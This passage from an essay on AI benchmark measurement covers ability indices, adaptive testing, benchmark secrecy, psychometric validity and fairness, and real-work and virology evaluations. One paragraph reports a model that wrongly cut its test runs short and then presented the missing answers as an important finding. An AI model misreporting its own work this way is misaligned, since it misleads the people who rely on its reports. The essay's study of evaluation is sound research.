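The difference in the last column shrinks as the models improve. If ARC-AGI-2 were harder by a fixed amount, all three numbers would be the same. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 may respond more sharply to ability, a few ambiguous tasks may be keeping every model below 100% on ARC-AGI-1, or the better models may have had more practice on tasks like those in ARC-AGI-2. Small changes in score also have a large effect on the calculation near the top of a scale. If Deep Think had scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1 instead of 96%, its entry would be 2.2.

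Epoch AI's Capabilities Index does this systematically for dozens of benchmarks. Anson Ho and colleagues explain the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and the formula is Rasch's with one addition:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−s(C − D))

C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to capability. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Old and new models are rarely tested on the same benchmarks, but they can be compared through a chain of models in between. A saturated benchmark is still useful because it separates weaker models even when it can't separate the best.

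The index solves the ceiling problem as long as someone keeps adding harder benchmarks, but it does not solve the exposure problem. If a developer trains a model on one benchmark's questions, the model's score there will be too high compared with its other scores, and the mismatch may be visible. If developers prepare their models for most of the well-known benchmarks, C rises just as it would if the models had become more capable. The method also describes each model with a single number, which works poorly for a model that is excellent at programming and mediocre at everything else.

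Another approach works within a benchmark. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues adapted the kind of test that ETS introduced for the GRE, in which each answer determines the next question. They estimated the difficulty of existing benchmark items from older models' answers, then gave each model the items that would reveal most about it. In Rasch's model, the information in one answer is

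P × (1 − P)

where P is the chance of success. This is 0.25 for an item the model has an even chance of solving, but only 0.05 for one it solves 95% of the time, so an easy item tells the tester about a fifth as much. On MMLU, the method gave steadier and more valid results than ordinary scoring with one-fiftieth of the items.

Matching items to each model's ability delayed saturation, because strong models no longer spent most of the test on questions they were certain to get right. But this method can't give a model items harder than the hardest in the collection. Leaks may also do more damage than in an ordinary test. A model that remembers the answer to a leaked difficult item will seem more able than it is and receive more difficult items, some of which may also have leaked. Testers would also have to ration the most informative items, as ETS did, because those items keep coming up.

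### Whether secret benchmarks last longer

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), Mubashara Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 benchmarks that major developers had used in their technical reports. Nearly half were saturated, and older benchmarks were more likely to be. Benchmarks assembled by experts resisted saturation better than those written by paid crowdworkers. Keeping the test data hidden made no apparent difference.

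Scores on a secret benchmark will also reach the top of the scale if models become more able or practise on the same type of task, so the last result is weaker evidence against secrecy than it seems. Secrecy affects what a high score means, because when a model gets 95% on questions it cannot have seen, the tester can at least rule out memorised answers. The study also compared existing benchmarks, and makers may be more likely to hide the questions that developers are keenest to beat, which would conceal a real benefit of secrecy.

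ARC shows that careful protection can delay high scores only briefly when models are improving quickly. It took five years for a system to pass 85% on ARC-AGI-1's hidden tasks. ARC-AGI-2 had harder tasks, but a general model came within half a point of 85% in 11 months. ARC-AGI-3's hidden games differed from its public ones, but GPT-6 Astra, run with its provider's settings, reached 99.9% on them just over five months after the benchmark's launch on 25 March 2026.

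## What a score predicts once knowledge is removed

GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that it can learn small games quickly. Whether the score also predicts how well it can plan an experiment or design a chart is a question of predictive validity, which is how well a test score forecasts performance outside the test. Psychologists met this problem early. Schools and employers reward knowledge, so a test that leaves it out may treat people more fairly but predict their performance at school or work less accurately.

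### School grades and job performance

In 2015 Bettina Roth and colleagues combined 240 samples, with 105,185 participants, to measure how closely intelligence test scores correlate with school grades. The correlation was 0.44 for non-verbal tests, 0.53 for verbal tests and 0.60 for tests that mix the two. Squaring these correlations shows that about 19%, 28% and 36% of the variation in grades is associated with variation in test scores.

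Bennett Postlethwaite made a similar comparison in a 2011 doctoral thesis, which sorted tests into fluid and crystallized and also covered work.

| Outcome | Fluid tests | Crystallized tests |
|---|---|---|
| Academic performance | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Results in job training | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Job performance | 0.27 | 0.49 |

Both analyses adjust the raw correlations upwards, partly because employers can measure job performance only for the people they hired, who differ less from one another than the applicants did. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that researchers had adjusted too much, and lowered the standard estimate of the correlation between general ability and job performance from 0.51 to 0.31. The figures in the table are therefore probably too high. Excessive adjustment less easily explains the advantage of crystallized tests, although the studies behind the two columns mostly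 tested different people.

One reason for the advantage is that job performance depends heavily on knowledge. Frank Schmidt, John Hunter and Alice Outerbridge studied soldiers in four army jobs and found that ability improved their performance mainly by helping them learn the job. A vocabulary score also reflects how much someone has read, and a keen reader will probably keep reading. A matrix score leaves out this evidence of effort and interest.

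A knowledge test predicts well only while the test-taker's circumstances stay the same. An English vocabulary test might accurately predict next term's marks for a child who arrived in the country last month, but be nearly useless for predicting the child's marks after five years of English lessons. A matrices test could predict those later marks better.

### When grades have the same fault as the test

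Ben matched Ana's test score only because he had been better prepared. If they both go to a college where the lecturers assume that preparation, their grades may be equal too. The test would then have predicted their grades perfectly while still underrating Ana's ability. A high correlation between test scores and grades therefore cannot show whether both measure ability or both depend on preparation.

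Workplace studies have a further problem, because many use supervisors' ratings and supervisors may be prejudiced. In 2003, Philip Roth, Allen Huffcutt and Philip Bobko compared ratings with objective measures, such as the amount of work people produced. The gaps between Black and white American workers were about as large on the objective measures, or slightly larger, so prejudiced ratings cannot fully explain them. However, counting output does not remove any effect that unequal schooling or training has on how much people produce.

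How much this matters depends on what the score is for. A college that wants to know who will pass its current course needs a score that predicts this accurately, whatever the reason. But if it wants to find people who would do well with better teaching, it will miss many of them by using a test that rewards earlier teaching.

### Two definitions of a fair test

In 1968 the psychologist Anne Cleary proposed that a test is fair if the same score predicts the same result for every group. Measurement invariance instead requires that people of equal ability have the same distribution of scores, whatever their group. A test usually can't meet both standards when groups differ in average ability.

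In an invented example, two schools, North and South, each send 100 pupils to take a test before a difficult course. North has 50 strong pupils and South has 35. Every strong pupil will pass the course and every weak one will fail it, but the test misclassifies some pupils.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| **Test A** | | |
| Strong pupils who pass the test | 40 of 50 (80%) | 28 of 35 (80%) |
| Weak pupils who pass the test | 10 of 50 (20%) | 13 of 65 (20%) |
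| Those passing who succeed on the course | 40 of 50 (80%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |
| Those failing who would succeed on the course | 10 of 50 (20%) | 7 of 59 (12%) |
| **Test B** | | |
| Strong pupils who pass the test | 40 of 50 (80%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Weak pupils who pass the test | 10 of 50 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Those passing who succeed on the course | 40 of 50 (80%) | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Those failing who would succeed on the course | 10 of 50 (20%) | 15 of 75 (20%) |

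With Test A, equally able pupils have the same chance of passing, but a pass is weaker evidence of ability at South, because South has more weak pupils who might pass by luck. With Test B, a pass is equally strong evidence at both schools, but a strong pupil at South is much less likely to get one. The conflict would disappear if the test classified every pupil correctly or if the schools had equal shares of strong pupils. Roger Millsap worked out the general mathematics in 1997, and computer scientists encountered a closely related conflict in 2016, in a dispute over software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend.

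### Jensen's argument from prediction

Prediction was central to Arthur Jensen's case in *Bias in Mental Testing*. Jensen reasoned that if tests underrated Black Americans, Black students and workers should do better than their scores predicted. Most studies found that they did as well as predicted or slightly worse. Cleary had compared Black and white students at three colleges and found no significant difference in prediction at two, but at the third the test predicted higher grades than Black students earned. Krista Mattern and Brian Patterson later studied several hundred thousand students and found the same kind of overprediction for the SAT, the main American college admissions test. Christopher Berry and Peng Zhao found it for job performance too.

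This is strong evidence against the claims that the scores meant nothing for Black applicants or that colleges relying on them expected too little. It is much weaker evidence that the tests measured ability equally well in both groups. The grades may share the tests' faults, as with Ana and Ben. Even if the grades were perfectly fair, passing Cleary's check would not show that a test measures ability equally well, because Test B passes it while holding back strong pupils at South.

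Overprediction doesn't show that a test favours a group either. If the college in the example used Test A and made one forecast for everyone who passed, it would expect 75% of them (68 of 91) to succeed. That is 7 percentage points too high for South, although Test A doesn't favour any group. Robert Linn and Charles Werts explained in 1971 how measurement error produces this pattern. A test could therefore put a group at a modest disadvantage and still overpredict its results.

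### Kan's finding about culture and heritability

Designers of culture-fair tests assumed that removing learned content would leave a measure closer to general ability, and perhaps closer to what people inherit. In 2013, Kees-Jan Kan and colleagues found the opposite, using 23 twin studies with 7,852 participants. They measured how much each part of an intelligence test depends on culture by counting the items changed when 13 countries adapted the Wechsler children's test. Vocabulary items needed far more changes than block designs.

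Among adults, the subtests that depended most on culture were the most heritable, meaning that genetic differences accounted for more of the variation in scores. These subtests also correlated most strongly with general ability, among both adults and children.

Kan and colleagues explain this by the way people's environments come to match their abilities. A child who finds words slightly easier than others do may read more, get books as presents and join a class that reads harder books. Each step widens the initial difference. The later gap in vocabulary depends on all that reading, but it also correlates with the genetic difference that started the process, so it shows up as heritable in twin studies.

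Loughnan, Palmer and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligence Polygenic Score Is More Predictive of Crystallized Measures*, found a related pattern using DNA instead of twins. They gave each of 8,518 American children aged 9 to 11 a score based on many genetic variants that earlier research had linked to intelligence. This score accounted for 2.86% of the differences in crystallized ability and 0.75% of those in fluid ability. Social and family background, including income, parents' education and ancestry, accounted for about 22% and 10% respectively. The researchers suggest that society may give strong readers more chances to read than it gives strong puzzle solvers to solve puzzles. They did not test that explanation directly, and the genetic percentages are small, but the result makes it harder to treat Kan's finding as a peculiarity of twin studies.

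For people with similar opportunities, then, knowledge partly reflects years of reasoning and learning, so a test that removes it discards some of the evidence about ability. The finding does not make a vocabulary test fair to someone who grew up with a different language or without books. It is also not evidence about what causes average differences between groups, because heritability describes differences between people within a population. And it does not show that puzzles and vocabulary measure the same thing. After allowing for age and background, the correlations between the tasks that Loughnan and colleagues used were only 0.08 to 0.41.

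Language models differ in their opportunities to learn. Two children in one town may hear roughly the same language, but two companies can train their models on very different text. A model that scores higher on a knowledge test may have learned more from each page, or it may have been trained on more pages. Kan's finding therefore doesn't justify using knowledge to measure how well a model learns.

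### Whether benchmarks measure what they name

If two benchmarks both measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the other. Psychologists call this convergent validity. They also look for discriminant validity, which means that the scores should be less closely related to scores for something else, such as knowledge of law. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that benchmark makers should look for both patterns before claiming to have measured a general capability.

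David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 language models on 12 tests in 2024 and found that models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, much as people do. They left open whether the common factor behind these correlations was closer to intelligence or to achievement. Large models usually train on more data of every kind, so broad exposure could produce the same correlations as broad ability. Many public models are also closely related, so 591 of them provide much less independent evidence than 591 people would.

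A strong common factor can still hide differences that matter to users. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164. But when Epoch used only software engineering benchmarks, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164, Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

Benchmark makers often don't check for construct validity, which is whether a score is evidence of the ability it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity, and 35.2% compared the benchmark with others that measured something similar. When comparing results, 16.0% used statistical tests or gave a margin of uncertainty. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world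 tasks.

When two reviewers read the same article, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages are approximate. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. Still, Bean and colleagues give examples of how an apparently suitable test can mislead. AIME, the school mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's AIME score is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle awkward numbers in an engineering problem.

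When a reasoning test requires facts that it isn't meant to measure, Bean and colleagues recommend testing those facts separately and adjusting the score. Suppose a model answers 45 of 100 questions correctly, and a separate quiz shows that it knows the facts needed for 60. If it had no chance on the other 40, it reasoned correctly on 45 ÷ 60 = 75% of the questions where it could. This corrects for missing knowledge, but it still gives full credit to a model that can answer without reasoning because it has read the conclusion as well as the facts.

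### Puzzle scores and real work

The most direct way to find out what a puzzle score predicts is to give the same models real work. Epoch AI did this with its own work, including coding, data analysis, graphic design and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. Kelly Hong, Greg Burnham and Lynette Bye describe an early round in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026). The best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met an average of 65% of the requirements. Their work on each task still counted as a failure, because Epoch would have sent it back.

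Poor judgement caused many of the failures. In a trial experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of the tested models' output that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's charts to follow but still produced a cluttered one. Models did better on clearly defined tasks, and Epoch removed one kind of simple chart from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually make it acceptably on the first attempt.

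The next round, in November 2026, included newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

Whether ARC-AGI-3 would have predicted that gap depends on the harness. With the Foundation's basic harness, Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra, as it did in Epoch's test. With its provider's own settings, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, which would suggest no weakness. Two models are far too few to establish a correlation in either direction, but they show that a model can score perfectly on unfamiliar games and still fail every task in a small research organisation.

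Results on freelance work are similar. The Remote Labor Index gives no partial credit and counts only projects that a client would accept, in fields such as architecture, animation and web design. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a success rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 8.3% for Opus 4.8, compared with 2.5% for the best system when the index began. Fable 5 also beat Opus 4.8 on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, where the Schema harness raised its score to 99.2%. The puzzle scores ranked the two models in the same order as the index but did not indicate how much freelance work they could complete. The improvement since the index began also partly reflects better software around the models.

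But tests of real work sometimes rank models differently. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis built a benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on it, though it describes the model as bad at software engineering. Epoch put the same model 17 points behind Fable 5.2. Each ranking could be right for its own mix of tasks, so "usefulness", like "reasoning", is not a single quantity. An employer would learn more from testing models on its own work than from either average.

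### Does AI reasoning depend on knowledge?

In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues offered an explanation for such uneven results. They argued that AI systems can reliably handle a field when the training data cover it well and its answers can be checked. Mathematics and competitive programming meet both conditions. In their view, human reasoning does not depend on knowledge in the same way, and AI still needs new ideas to separate reasoning from knowledge.

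Part of this fits the evidence well. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus similarly predicted in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model would do best where answers can be checked and struggle with open-ended work. Epoch's first round, published seven weeks later, found roughly that. But the failures there are better evidence of a problem with checking than of a gap in coverage. A model that can write code for experiments surely has the knowledge to recognise that an output limit was too short, but it had nobody to tell it that its conclusion was wrong. It may also have lacked the unwritten knowledge of Epoch's standards that an employee picks up in a few months, which would be a gap in coverage.

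This year's evidence is less favorable to the claim about coverage. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, but did badly on ARC-AGI-3's simple games, partly because of the harness. GPT-6 Astra then solved nearly all the hidden games. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected even successful models to need many more actions than people. With its provider's harness, Astra used about half as many actions per level as the median person. In other runs, it recorded each game's rules in notes, using a compact shorthand it had made up.

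Stored facts about those games cannot explain this, because the games were hidden. Frieder describes a competition entry that also learned each game's rules during play. It did so by writing confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files, without further training on the test games. Chollet and colleagues could reply that both systems know a great deal about games in general. That may be true, but counting such knowledge as coverage makes the claim very hard to refute, because any success can be attributed to coverage and any failure to a lack of it unless someone decides beforehand which tasks are covered.

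Very small networks also pose a problem for the strong version of the claim. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters and no general training on text, solved 45% of the test tasks in the first version of ARC. It solved only 8% in the second, perhaps because broad knowledge still matters for harder puzzles, or because the network was too small.

The contrast with people is also overstated, because people's reasoning depends on what they have learned too, though they seem to need far less learning. Zambian children reasoned better with wire than with pencils, and later generations got better at matrices after learning to look past appearances. A fair comparison would give people and models equally unfamiliar material and measure how quickly each improves. The disguised Linguistics Olympiad puzzles came close to this, and on the easier ones the stronger models' scores fell about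 as much as people's did.

### When knowledge is part of the danger

Some evaluations should not try to remove knowledge. If a government wants to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, it does not matter whether the model worked out a laboratory method or read about it. A test that replaced real viruses with invented ones would miss much of the danger it was supposed to measure.

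The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025 by Jasper Götting and colleagues, covers practical problems in laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 got 43.8% of the questions right, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. The score is meant to reflect everything o3 learned from reading about virology. Memorised answers to the test questions would still distort it, because a model can reproduce the answer to question 12 without being able to help anyone with a laboratory problem.

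The table applies this distinction to three kinds of evaluation.

| What the evaluator wants to know | Knowledge of the subject | Practice with this type of task | Memory of the test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the model help someone carry out an attack? | Part of the ability | Part of it, if it helps with real attacks | Noise |
| Could it do this job? | Part of the ability | Part of it, if the job consists of such tasks | Noise |
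| Can it find rules it has never met? | Noise | Noise | Noise |

A model can also be dangerous without having the knowledge itself. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed documents related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then did poorly on questions about these threats, but they could still use the missing information when someone supplied it in the prompt. A test of stored knowledge would have understated the risk from anyone able to find the right documents. An evaluator has to test such a model both with and without the documents. With the documents, the result depends largely on how well the model learns from unfamiliar text.
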